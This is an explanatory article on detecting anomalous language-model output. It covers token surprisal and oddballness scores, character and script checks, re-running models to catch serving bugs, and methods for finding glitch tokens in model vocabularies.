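# Detecting anomalous outputs of language models: types of anomaly and the detectors suited to each

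## What counts as an anomalous output, and what kinds are there?

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that do not fit an expected pattern. Banks use it to catch stolen credit cards, and network operators use it to catch intruders. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the observations are pieces of text, and the search is for outputs, or spots within an output, where something has gone wrong, such as a stray character from another alphabet, a wrong date, or a sentence that repeats until the reply hits its length limit. These faults look very different from one another, and a method that finds one can miss another.

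### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but tokens tend to be smaller in other languages. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the textbook's example, which reduces the vocabulary to four tokens, the model follows "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so an odd token picked early becomes part of the context for every later one.

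Always picking the most probable token produces generic, often repetitive text, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. The usual alternative is *sampling*, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" comes up 44% of the time. Plain sampling sometimes picks odd tokens because, although each has a tiny probability, there are a great many of them. If together they hold 1% of the probability at every step, a 200-token reply will contain two of them on average. Some anomalies therefore arise by chance, without any bug. To make them rarer, developers often lower the *temperature*, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 59% and "that" falls to 2%.

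The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. "All" has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.44 = 1.18 bits, and "that" has 3.64 bits. The surprisal of a word that spans several tokens is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

*Entropy* is the average surprisal over everything the model might have picked, with each token weighted by its probability:

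H = 0.44 × 1.18 + 0.33 × 1.60 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.08 × 3.64 ≈ 1.75 bits

Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are before it picks a token, while surprisal measures how improbable the picked token was. Entropy is 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely and almost 0 when one token is nearly certain. A token stands out most when its surprisal is high and the entropy was low, because the model had given nearly all the probability to a different token.

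### Normal compared with what?

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". To make this exact, it assumes that normal data follow a probability distribution and defines anomalies as observations whose probability density under that distribution falls below some cut-off. For most data, including language, the true distribution is unknown, so a detector needs a stand-in, the *reference*. The reference may be a model's probabilities, a collection of normal texts, a source document, or the earlier outputs of the same system.

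Whether an output counts as anomalous can depend on what it is compared with. On August 25, 2025, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, deployed a faulty configuration to some of its servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in their context, and some people who asked a question in English could get Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. Such a character was not unusual under the probabilities the faulty server computed, but it stood out clearly when compared with a healthy server's probabilities or a file of ordinary English replies.

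Less dramatic cases also depend on the reference. Cao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Token-Level Text Anomaly Detection*, collected 1,100 reviews of one American restaurant and labelled 50 of them anomalous because they were complaints and most of the others were praise. In a complaints inbox, praise would be the anomaly. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), a comparison of 13 models, found that the 2026 models wrote much longer answers than the 2024 ones, so a detector with a reference from 2024 would flag much ordinary recent output for its length.

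Being anomalous is different from being false. Many people believe that bats are blind, and a model trained on their writing may give that claim a high probability. Every token in the reply then has low surprisal and the reply resembles many others, even though it is wrong. It would count as an anomaly only when compared with a reference that contains the facts, such as a zoology text.

Whether an output is anomalous is also a separate question from whether it is harmful. Fluent instructions for a burglary can be quite typical text, while a good metaphor is rare but harmless. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on sentences such as "The arrested water shone and danced", from A. S. Byatt's novel *Still Life*. Its largest collection held 15,155 metaphorical words from human writing, 353 of which were novel according to readers'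 ratings. The smallest GPT-2 model gives a randomly chosen novel metaphor higher surprisal than a randomly chosen conventional one about 82% of the time. A detector that flags high surprisal could therefore raise a false alarm on any of those novel metaphors, and presumably on metaphors that a model writes. Ruff and colleagues make a similar point with cats. A dog among them is a foreign body and a LaPerm is merely a rare breed, but both have low probability, and essentially the same methods are used to find them. An alarm is a reason to look at the text, but a person or another system has to decide whether the text is bad.

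### Four kinds of anomaly in one reply

Suppose a shop's chatbot is given a customer's order record and replies, "Your parcel left the depot this morning and will arrive on Thursday. You don't need to be at home."

A *single-token anomaly* is one token that is out of place in almost any context, such as the Thai greeting in "The parcel will สวัสดี on Thursday". A word like this may take up several tokens, but the fault is in one spot. The same word would be normal in a reply to a customer who had asked how to greet a Thai courier.

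If the same sentence had no Thai word but gave the day as "Tuesday" when the order record lists Thursday, it would contain a *contextual anomaly*, a token that is normal in itself but wrong in its context. The sentence is good English and parcels do arrive on Tuesdays, so only a comparison with the record reveals the mistake.

A *sequence anomaly* is a run of tokens that is abnormal as a whole, even if each token is normal on its own. For example, a reply might say that a parcel "will arrive on Thursday, and will arrive on Thursday" and keep repeating the phrase until the software cuts it off. Current models still do this. *Beyond "AI Language"* reports repetition loops in around 12 to 14% of Mistral models' answers on health misinformation, in both its 2024 and 2026 data, although the vast majority of answers across all the models were fine.

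The last kind is a *response-wide anomaly*, which one can detect only by measuring the whole response, for instance its length or style, and comparing it with other responses. For example, the reply may start as it should and then switch to rhyming couplets about the depot, or it may run to two hundred words where twenty would do, even though any one sentence would seem normal by itself.

Most of this scheme is older than language models. *Anomaly Detection*, a survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), divided anomalies into point, contextual and collective anomalies, which correspond to the single-token, contextual and sequence anomalies above. A card payment far above a customer's usual spending is a point anomaly. A temperature of 35°F is normal in winter but a contextual anomaly in summer. In an electrocardiogram, a low reading that lasts too long is a collective anomaly, even though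 the reading itself is ordinary.

For contextual anomalies, Chandola and colleagues split each observation into the part to be judged and its context. In the parcel reply, the weekday is the part to be judged and the order record is the context. Without the record, a detector cannot judge the weekday, however refined its method. Their survey leaves out techniques for finding collective anomalies because these differ so much from the techniques for the other two kinds.

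The 2009 scheme has no separate category for response-wide anomalies, because they result from changing the unit of observation. If the observations are whole replies and the measurement is word count, a two-hundred-word reply among twenty-word replies is a point anomaly. A separate name is still useful for text, because a detector that scores tokens one at a time may not flag any token in such a reply.

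### Two other divisions, and where the kinds overlap

Two papers from 2026 classify text anomalies differently. Cao and colleagues, who built a detector named TokenCore, separate token-level from document-level anomalies. Token-level anomalies include odd word choices, misspellings and wrong inflections. Document-level anomalies include broken syntax, contradictions, unsuitable or suddenly changing style, and disordered structure. A document also counts as anomalous if it contains even one anomalous token. Under this scheme, the Thai word is a token-level anomaly and the couplets are a document-level one. "Tuesday" is harder to place because the fault is a single word, but contradictions are classed as document-level. Those are also contradictions within a text, while "Tuesday" contradicts an outside record. The loop is hard to place too, because it is longer than a token and often shorter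 than a document.

*DiFA* (Qian, Weng and colleagues, 2026) divides anomalies into faults of form and faults of meaning. Faults of form include corrupted characters, strange punctuation, repeated words and local slips of grammar. Faults of meaning are well-formed words that clash with the surrounding text. By this division, the Thai word and the loop are mainly faults of form, and "Tuesday" is a fault of meaning. The distinction matters in practice because many detectors represent each word as a vector that captures its meaning in context. Such vectors tend to obscure spelling, so these detectors can miss a garbled word. A reply ten times the usual length may have neither kind of fault, so it has no obvious place in this division.

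Both papers use the same three datasets, which contain text messages, restaurant reviews and sentences with grammar mistakes rather than chatbot replies. "Token" in the DiFA paper also means a whole word. The two papers' categories are a helpful guide to model output, but they are not based on it. The fourfold scheme has the advantage of separate categories for loops and whole responses.

These categories can overlap. Qian and colleagues give the example "the the result", where each word is normal but the pair is not. The equivalent in the parcel reply would be "will arrive on on Thursday". We can call the second "on" a contextual anomaly, since it is a normal word in the wrong place, or call the pair a sequence anomaly, since it is the shortest possible loop. Both descriptions are right, and the useful question is whether a detector can catch the fault from one token and its context or has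 to examine a run of tokens. For time series, *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) mentions that contextual and collective anomalies are sometimes treated as one category because both depend on context.

Single-token and contextual anomalies also shade into each other, and the arithmetic of surprisal shows how. For a word w,

−log p(w | context) = −log p(w) + log [p(w) / p(w | context)]

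The term −log p(w) measures how rare the word is in general. The other term measures the misfit, or how much less likely the context makes the word, and is negative when the context makes the word more likely. A detector that uses only the total cannot distinguish a rare word that fits its context from a common word that doesn't.

A word's rarity can account for much of its surprisal. In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) reanalyzed the 15,155 human-written metaphors with eight Pythia models. The correlation between surprisal and word rarity ranged from 0.40 to 0.61 and was weaker in the larger models. Rarity alone predicted readers' novelty ratings better than surprisal did. In the parcel reply, an unusual street name could easily have higher surprisal than the wrong weekday.

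### What a detector has to work with

Someone who uses a chatbot through a web page has only the text. They can measure its spelling, script, repetition and length. They can also run the text through a second model and record the probability it gives to each token. The second model is then the reference, even if it doesn't resemble the one that wrote the text.

A detector with access to the original model's *token probabilities* can compute surprisal and entropy as they were when the model generated the text. A detector can also use the model's *hidden states*, the vectors that each layer computes for each token before the model produces its probabilities. Reading hidden states normally requires running the model oneself. Researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier, on hidden states to recognise a particular fault.

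*Repeated sampling* means asking the model the same question several times, for example ten, and comparing the replies. It requires more computing but no access to the model's internals. If the answer is Thursday in nine replies and Tuesday in one, the Tuesday reply is suspect. But if the model misreads the record the same way every time, all ten replies agree and the comparison misses the error.

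A detector usually produces an *anomaly score*, a number that is higher the further a case departs from the reference, and raises an alarm when the score passes a *threshold*. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms, so researchers often evaluate the scores without choosing a threshold. One such measure, the *AUROC*, is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 82% for GPT-2 and novel metaphors is an AUROC of 0.82.

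The *AUPRC* is the area under the curve of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall (the share of anomalies that the detector catches). Its chance level is the share of anomalies in the data, which makes it the more informative measure when anomalies are rare. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, so interpreting it requires knowing what counts as a case. For example, a detector that wrongly flags one normal token in a thousand will flag at least one token in about 18% of normal 200-token replies, if its errors are independent.

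## How is a single outlying token found?

The simplest detector flags any token whose surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it, exceeds a threshold. In "The parcel will สวัสดี on Thursday", a model working normally might give the Thai greeting a probability of one in a million (19.9 bits of surprisal) and "arrive" in its place a probability of 0.9 (0.15 bits), so almost any threshold would separate the two.

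A similar detector ranks the candidate tokens from most to least probable and flags the actual token if its *rank* is outside the top k, for example the top 50. Bogdan, Cazacu and Vasilie (2025), in *Good Enough to Learn*, used rank and a surprisal-based measure to find late or missing messages between a car's control units. Their model, trained on the message logs, reached a *perplexity* as low as 1.04. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, which is roughly the number of equally likely options at each step. Almost every token in these logs is predictable, so an unexpected one stands out.

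Ordinary language is less predictable. After Todd, Voss and Hong (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2 on parole hearing transcripts in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Parole Hearings using Language Models*, its perplexity on other hearings was still 9.22. That figure is an average, and at some points in a text hundreds of continuations are equally good.

### When many continuations are equally good

Suppose the shop's chatbot writes "Your driver today is" and the model gives 1,000 first names a probability of 0.001 each. Each name has a surprisal of 9.97 bits, so a threshold of 9 bits raises a false alarm whichever name comes next. A rule that flags any token outside the top 50 raises a false alarm for 950 of the 1,000 names.

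Now suppose the reply reads "Your parcel will arrive on cheese". The model gave "Thursday" a probability of 0.95 and gave each of 50 other tokens, including "cheese", 0.001. "Cheese" therefore has the same surprisal as the driver's name. Because the 50 tokens are tied, "cheese" could rank anywhere from 2 to 51, so it will almost certainly pass the top-50 rule.

Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2025), in *Oddballness*, proposed a score that separates these cases. In its basic form, the oddballness of token i is

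ξ(i) = Σⱼ max(0, pⱼ − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of the observed token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Each token that was more probable than the observed one adds the difference between the two probabilities, and all other tokens add nothing. The most probable token always scores 0, and a token with zero probability scores 1.

| | One of 1,000 equally likely names | "Cheese", where "Thursday" has 0.95 |
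|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Surprisal | 9.97 bits | 9.97 bits |
| Surprisal minus entropy | 0 bits | 9.40 bits |
| Oddballness | 0 | 0.949 |

No name was more probable than the driver's, so its oddballness is 0. For "cheese", the sum is 0.95 − 0.001 = 0.949. Subtracting the entropy from the surprisal also separates the two cases, but the result has no fixed upper limit, so a threshold is harder to choose.

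The advantage is smaller for real names, because they are not equally likely. If 50 common names have a probability of 0.01 each and 5,000 rare names have 0.0001 each, every rare name has an oddballness of 0.495, although half of all correctly sampled names are rare. Oddballness also flags the unlikely tokens that plain sampling draws by chance, which happens 5% of the time in the "Thursday" example. Flagging these tokens may still be useful, because the customer gets a reply about cheese even when sampling works correctly.

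Graliński and colleagues tested the score on grammatical errors in human-written text. It detected them better than a probability threshold did when neither method used labelled errors. Such an error is often a common word in a slightly wrong form, which is harder to detect than a Thai word in an English sentence, so the result is only indirect evidence about stray tokens in model output.

### Checks that need no model

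Some stray tokens can be recognised by their characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, also lists the script of each letter, such as Latin, Thai or Han. A program can look up each letter in a reply and flag any whose script differs from the question's. Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process after the Claude server faults of 2025.

A script check catches the Thai greeting even if the model gave it a high probability. It also catches a Cyrillic "а" inside an English word, which looks the same as the Latin letter. It misses a stray Finnish word in an English reply, because both languages use Latin letters. It also flags many good replies, including translations, quotations, people's names in their original spelling, and physics answers that contain "μ". Allowing every script in the prompt removes some of these false alarms, but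 the check would still flag a correct Thai greeting if a customer asked in English how to greet a Thai courier.

*Invalid characters* are a stronger sign of a fault. Many models build rare characters from several tokens, each of which stands for one or more bytes. If one of those tokens is wrong, the bytes may not form any character, and most software then displays a question mark in a black diamond. Display software can also produce this symbol from a good reply, because a program that shows the reply piece by piece may cut an emoji in half. Checking for invalid characters misses every wrong token that forms valid ones.

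A *dictionary look-up* catches "parcfel" but misses "form" where the sentence needs "from". It also wrongly flags surnames, brand names, order codes, recent slang and long, new German compounds. A multilingual reply needs a dictionary for each language, and a quotation in a language without one will look like a string of errors.

A *parser*, which works out the structure of source code, rejects code with a missing bracket and most code with a stray word in the middle of a statement. It accepts code that mistakenly charges for postage twice, because the syntax is valid. It also rejects text that may be intentional, such as pseudocode, fragments, programs written for an older version of the language, and deliberately broken examples in programming lessons.

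These checks take so little compute that there is little reason to leave them out, and surface features can also serve as inputs to a trained detector, as in Qian and colleagues' DiFA. But a faulty server can easily produce text that passes all of them. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, examined 70 resolved bugs that lowered output quality without any error message in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models. Some bugs produced malformed data or gibberish, but the most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked valid but scored worse on benchmarks. In one example, a buggy server wrote in good English, with ordinary characters throughout, that a sandwich order cost $100, while a correct implementation gave $29.

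### Whose probabilities to use

If a server picks tokens incorrectly from correct probabilities, its log shows the stray token as unlikely. But if the fault corrupts the probabilities themselves, the log shows the stray token as likely. Anthropic had both kinds of fault in 2025. One gave wrong tokens a high probability, and the other sometimes dropped the most likely token from the candidates.

The table shows what a detector would measure for the Thai greeting if a healthy model gave it a probability of one in a million and a corrupted model gave it 0.9.

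| Fault | Surprisal in the server's own log | Surprisal in a correct re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pick from correct probabilities | 19.9 bits | 19.9 bits |
| Corrupted probabilities | 0.15 bits | 19.9 bits |

A threshold on the server's own log therefore detects only the wrong pick, while a correct re-run detects both faults. The difference between the two columns indicates which fault occurred.

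Even a wrongly picked token can look unsurprising unless the log contains the probabilities from before the server filtered the candidates. Suppose a faulty filter removes "arrive", which had a probability of 0.9, and rescales the rest. A word that had a probability of 0.05 now has 0.5, so its surprisal is 1 bit instead of 4.3 if the log is made after filtering.

A different language model can supply the second set of probabilities. Even a small one will give a Thai word in an English sentence a high surprisal, but it will also give a high surprisal to unusual names and to facts it has not learned. Todd and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by subtracting the scaled perplexity of ordinary GPT-2 from that of a GPT-2 they had trained on parole hearings. A garbled sentence has high perplexity under both models, so the two values mostly cancel, while a passage that is good English but odd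 for a parole hearing keeps a high score.

They tested this on human speech, scoring chunks of about 256 tokens. A parole lawyer had confirmed 68 anomalies in 315 transcripts. Transcripts averaged 105 chunks, and reading the 50 highest-scoring chunks in each found 68% of the anomalies, compared with 57% for the specially trained model alone. Reading 50 at random would find about 48%, so the gain is modest. The subtraction would be a mistake when looking for a stray Thai word, because the word is unlikely under both models and cancels out just as a typing error does.

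A user who can see only the provider's log can compare it with earlier logs. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, requested one output token at a time and tested whether its average log-probability had shifted. They could detect changes as small as one step of further training. Such a shift shows that the service has changed, but not whether any replies have gone wrong.

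### Re-running the same model

The closest comparison for a reply is the same model, given the same prompt, running on software that works. The checker can feed the prompt and the finished reply through that model together and get the probabilities at every position in one pass, without generating a new reply. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does.

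It also keeps the two runs aligned. If the checker generated a new reply instead, one different token would change the context for every token after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in shared batches. The two versions of a reply often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but usually diverged almost completely after the first difference.

Such differences arise without any fault. Computers round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a server may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect in five models with sampling turned off. Changing the batch size altered 0.3 to 1.3% of tokens, counting only up to the first difference in each reply. At 0.5% per token, a check that required identical tokens would flag about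 63% of healthy 200-token replies.

Most of these harmless changes are swaps between candidates that were almost tied. In four of the five models, the alternative token was always among the top three. In the fifth, a small reasoning model, it fell outside the top 50 in about 10% of cases, so a rule based on near-ties will work better for some models than for others.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, built such a rule into GRIEF, a program that sends servers many overlapping requests to provoke faults. GRIEF replays a suspicious request with sampling turned off and finds the first token that differs. It then computes

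Δ = log p(replayed token) − log p(original token)

with both probabilities taken from the replay. If the original token is among the top N candidates and Δ is below a tolerance, GRIEF dismisses the difference as rounding. Otherwise it confirms a fault. If the replay gives "arrive" 0.41 and the original "come" 0.40, then Δ is 0.02 with natural logarithms. For "arrive" at 0.9 and the Thai greeting at one in a million, it is 13.7.

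GRIEF found 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, and the developers have confirmed 10 of them. One bug let a request reuse internal data left over from another customer's request. The resulting wrong answers were mostly fluent and well formed, so only the comparison with a clean run exposed them. The rule examines only the first difference, so a harmless near-tie early in a reply would cause it to miss a real fault later. Feeding in the original reply and testing every position would avoid this.

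### Allowing for random sampling

Most chatbots sample their tokens, so a replay without sampling differs from a healthy reply for ordinary reasons. Karvonen and colleagues solve this by reusing the *seed*, the number from which a computer derives its random draws. Many servers sample by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the highest total. With the same seed, the checker adds the same random numbers and should pick the same token. The method, Token-DiFR, scores each served token by

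δ = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[s] + T·g[s])

where ℓ is the model's score, g the random number, T the temperature, v the checker's pick and s the served token. The result is 0 when the picks match, as over 98% do when the server is healthy. If the checker's filters would have excluded the served token altogether, δ is infinite, and the method replaces it with a fixed maximum.

The researchers tested whether average scores could tell a faulty server from healthy ones. The faults included a wrong seed and two kinds of *quantization*, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The AUROC for the model Qwen3-30B-A3B depended heavily on the number of tokens.

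| Tokens averaged | Wrong seed | Model weights in 4 bits | Stored context in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 100 | >0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

With only one token, the method's accuracy is close to chance because a slightly faulty server still picks the correct token most of the time. But these figures measure how well the method identifies a faulty server, and a stray token is easier to recognise than a slightly faulty server.

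Individual token scores are more useful here. For Llama 3.1 8B on a healthy server, only about one finite score in 10,000 exceeded 1.93, and one in 100,000 exceeded 4.28. But 0.04% of healthy tokens had an infinite score, because rounding had moved them just outside the filter. Flagging every reply that contains an infinite score would flag about 8% of healthy 200-token replies, assuming the errors are independent.

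In another test, the researchers made the server ignore the model's scores 1% of the time and pick at random from the top 32 candidates. The share of infinite scores rose from 0.04% to 0.91%, which implies that the filter alone caught roughly 87% of the random picks. When the server picked from only the top two, the share was 0.28%, which implies that the filter caught about a quarter of them. The lower rate is partly explained by the fact that half of those picks would be the likeliest token anyway.

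Averaging can hide rare faults like these. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score failed to separate the top-two bug from the normal variation between healthy servers with different hardware. Setting all but the highest 0.01% of scores to zero before averaging raised the AUROC to 1.0 with 10,000 tokens. A detector for stray tokens should therefore keep the extreme scores.

Without the seed, a checker can instead use each token's surprisal in the re-run. Karvonen and colleagues found that detecting faults such as quantization this way takes about five to ten times as many tokens, but that the method still works for major sampling bugs.

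### Exact re-runs, and what to trust as the reference

Some servers can eliminate the rounding differences by always adding numbers in the same order. *CoRun* (2026) reports identical tokens and log-probabilities for 32 prompts on each of three models, whether the server ran a prompt alone or in a batch of 32, although the test covered at most 8 generated tokens per prompt. With such a server, a checker could treat any difference as a fault. However, exact repeatability can greatly slow a server. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a single request that needed it cut the output of a server with 11 requests from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

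Splitting the input text into tokens involves no such rounding, so it is easy to check exactly. *TokTier* (2026) describes a test with 434 faults inserted into 2,999 requests. Repeating the split on a 10% sample of requests caught all 39 faults in the sample and raised no false alarms on its 265 clean requests. Faults outside the sample went unchecked, so spot checks are better suited to faults that recur than to a single bad token.

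Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, holds back generated tokens until a replay confirms them. Chu and colleagues reduce the computation by replaying a step only when the top two candidates are close, which was 18.56% of steps for Llama-3.1-8B. This works well for rounding differences, the problem they set out to solve, but would be a poor way to detect corrupted probabilities. A fault that gives the Thai greeting a probability of 0.9 leaves a wide gap between the top two candidates, so that step isn't replayed.

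A re-run also has to be free of the fault it is meant to find, because running the same buggy software twice may produce the same wrong probabilities both times. Using independently written software instead introduces harmless differences, which can be larger than those caused by a real fault. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues found that a second implementation produced larger deviations than one of the faults they wanted to detect.

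One remedy is to measure the harmless rounding error first. *IMMACULATE* (2026) compares a provider's run with an ideal run at full numerical precision, because rounding alone should produce a stable, predictable spread of distances. Gu and colleagues use a similar idea to locate bugs inside a server. At each component, they measure how far the suspect software and the trusted software each are from a full-precision run, then divide the first distance by the second. A ratio near 1 is consistent with rounding, and a lasting rise points to the component where the fault began. Their system's first diagnosis was correct 80% of the time on real bugs from vLLM and SGLang.

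A large deviation can also have an innocent explanation. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services that ran Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Three deviated from the reference more than the others, and two of those three used an older prompt format with different built-in instructions, which probably explained much of the difference. Outsiders can run such checks only on models whose weights are public, so only the provider can check a closed model like Claude.

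Comparing an output with a re-run doesn't reveal faults in the model itself, because even a perfect re-run reproduces them. For example, a model may handle a *glitch token* badly because the token rarely appeared in its training data, and the re-run will then produce the same strange output as the original.

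## How are faulty tokens in a model's vocabulary found?

A *glitch token* is an entry in a model's vocabulary that the model handles wrongly. Often the model cannot even repeat it. In an example from *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Llama 2 answered "hello world" when a user asked it to repeat "Mediabestanden", Dutch for "media files".

Other cases are harder to notice. In *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a model asked about "fort awesome" correctly describes an icon library. Without the space, "fortawesome" is a single glitch token, and the model describes a fort-building game instead. Such an answer can be fluent throughout, so a threshold on surprisal may not flag it. Because the fault is in the input, researchers look for it by examining the vocabulary.

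### Where glitch tokens come from

Most models split text by *byte-pair encoding*. To build a vocabulary, a program takes a collection of text, joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring characters or bytes into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each join becomes a *merge rule*, which the tokenizer later applies to any text it receives.

The vocabulary keeps the intermediate pieces that the tokenizer merges into longer tokens. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome", a piece of the username "TheNitromeFan". Such a piece rarely appears as a separate token in training, because the tokenizer usually merges it into the longer one.

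Faulty tokens also arise because developers often build the vocabulary from a smaller collection of text than the one they train the model on, so a string can be common in the first and almost absent from the second. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several odd tokens of the StarCoder2 models to a single document that showed how long a Java variable name can be. They also tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens in many models. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose vocabulary came from its own training data, had 10 severe cases among 993 candidates, while GPT-J 6B, which reused GPT-2's vocabulary, had 200 among 999.

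### Narrowing the search

Testing a whole vocabulary takes hundreds of thousands of prompts, so researchers in 2024 tried to predict which tokens were worth testing. Land and Bartolo used the *embedding*, the vector that a model looks up for each token it reads. In many models, training adjusts this vector only when the token appears in the input, while weight decay shrinks every vector slightly at each step. The vector of a token that rarely appears therefore ends up close to zero, so sorting the tokens from shortest vector to longest puts the likely glitch tokens first.

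Some models use the same vectors for input and output tokens, so every training step changes all of them. For these models, Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and look for other tokens whose vectors point in nearly the same direction.

Researchers then give the model prompts that should make it repeat each candidate, and confirm the candidate as faulty if its probability stays below 1% in all of them. For the model OLMo v1.7, they ran this test on all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191. The most suspicious 2% of tokens included 175 of those, so testing only that 2% would have missed about 8%. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of a model's vocabulary. Whether this shortcut works depends on how developers trained the model. For example, they trained the first version of OLMo without weight decay on its embeddings, so vector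 length did not help identify its faulty tokens.

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that glitch tokens tend to have embeddings close to one another. The paper's program, GlitchHunter, links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the network into clusters and tests 5% of the tokens in each. It keeps the clusters where it finds glitch tokens and repeats the process on them until the set stops shrinking. It took an average of 73 minutes on eight models, compared with 365 for testing every token. Over 99% of the tokens it reported were glitch tokens by the paper's definition, but it found only 63% of all glitch tokens.

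GlitchProber, which Zhang and colleagues published the same year, examines the model's internal state after it reads a token. According to Wu and colleagues, the method compresses the hidden states and attention outputs to a few dimensions and trains a classifier on them. Unlike the other two methods, it needs a set of known glitch tokens to start from.

Wu and colleagues' own program, GlitchMiner, looks for tokens that leave the model uncertain. It asks the model to repeat a token and measures the entropy of the prediction at the point where the token should appear. For a normal token, this entropy is near 0. Measuring the entropy for every token would defeat the purpose, so GlitchMiner measures it for one token c and estimates it for the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings:

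H(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (e[t] − e[c])

Here e is a token's embedding and ∇H(c) is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the entropy rises fastest. The program tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest measured entropy, and starts again from there. It counts a token as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it under three different prompts.

The table shows how many glitch tokens each method found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by this strict definition.

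| Candidates tested | GlitchHunter | Land and Bartolo's method | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | 664 | 568 |
| 2,000 | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |

Land and Bartolo's method is much simpler than GlitchMiner and nearly as good. Over ten models, it found an average of 886 faulty tokens in 2,000 tests, while GlitchMiner found 980. GlitchMiner may also miss tokens that a model confidently replaces with some other word, because their entropy is low and the search favors high entropy.

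GlitchHunter's poor results are surprising because its developers, Li and colleagues, reported much better ones. For the 7B chat version of Llama 2, they counted about 1,494 correct finds, while Wu and colleagues counted 126. The difference is probably partly because Li and colleagues called a token a glitch if the model failed any one of three tasks.

### Testing every token

Tang and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models, with sampling turned off. They asked each model to repeat the token exactly, spell it character by character, and count its characters. A token counted as a glitch if the model failed any of these tasks. By this definition, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 22,026 glitch tokens (17.17% of its vocabulary) and Qwen3.8-27B has 29,451 (11.86%).

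These numbers are far above the earlier ones, and the definition has a lot to do with it. Counting characters is hard for language models in general, because they receive a word as one or a few tokens and never see its letters. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounts the e's in a word. Tang and colleagues recalculated their counts without the harder tasks:

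| A token counts as a glitch if the model fails | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 11,733 (9.15%) | 16,884 (6.80%) |
| Repetition or spelling | 16,579 (12.93%) | 23,706 (9.55%) |
| Repetition, spelling or length | 22,026 (17.17%) | 29,451 (11.86%) |

About a quarter of Llama's glitch tokens and a fifth of Qwen's fail only the length task. Tang and colleagues point out that each model counts correctly for at least 80% of its vocabulary, so these failures cannot all come from a general inability to count. Many of the failing tokens could still just be long or awkward to count. The repetition figure seems the most reliable of the three, because a failure to copy a string is hard to explain unless the token is faulty.

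Even Tang and colleagues' count of 11,733 faulty tokens is ten times what GlitchMiner found in the same model. GlitchMiner tested only 2,000 candidates, required failure under three prompts, and left out tokens that stand for incomplete characters, which Tang and colleagues included. Tang and colleagues also used a single prompt per task, so some tokens may have failed because of the prompt's wording.

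For the same reasons, the counts are not evidence that glitch tokens have become more common. In 2024, Li and colleagues reported 7,895 glitch tokens among 182,517, or 4.3%. But they added together three vocabularies and combined failures from seven models, so 4.3% is not the rate of any one model. A better comparison is Mistral-7B-Instruct, which both teams tested, though perhaps in different versions. Li and colleagues' results imply about 1,016 glitch tokens out of 32,000, while Tang and colleagues found 6,240. Both teams counted a token if the model failed any of the three tasks with it. One difference is that Li and colleagues' prompts included worked examples and the beginning of the answer, which makes the tasks easier.

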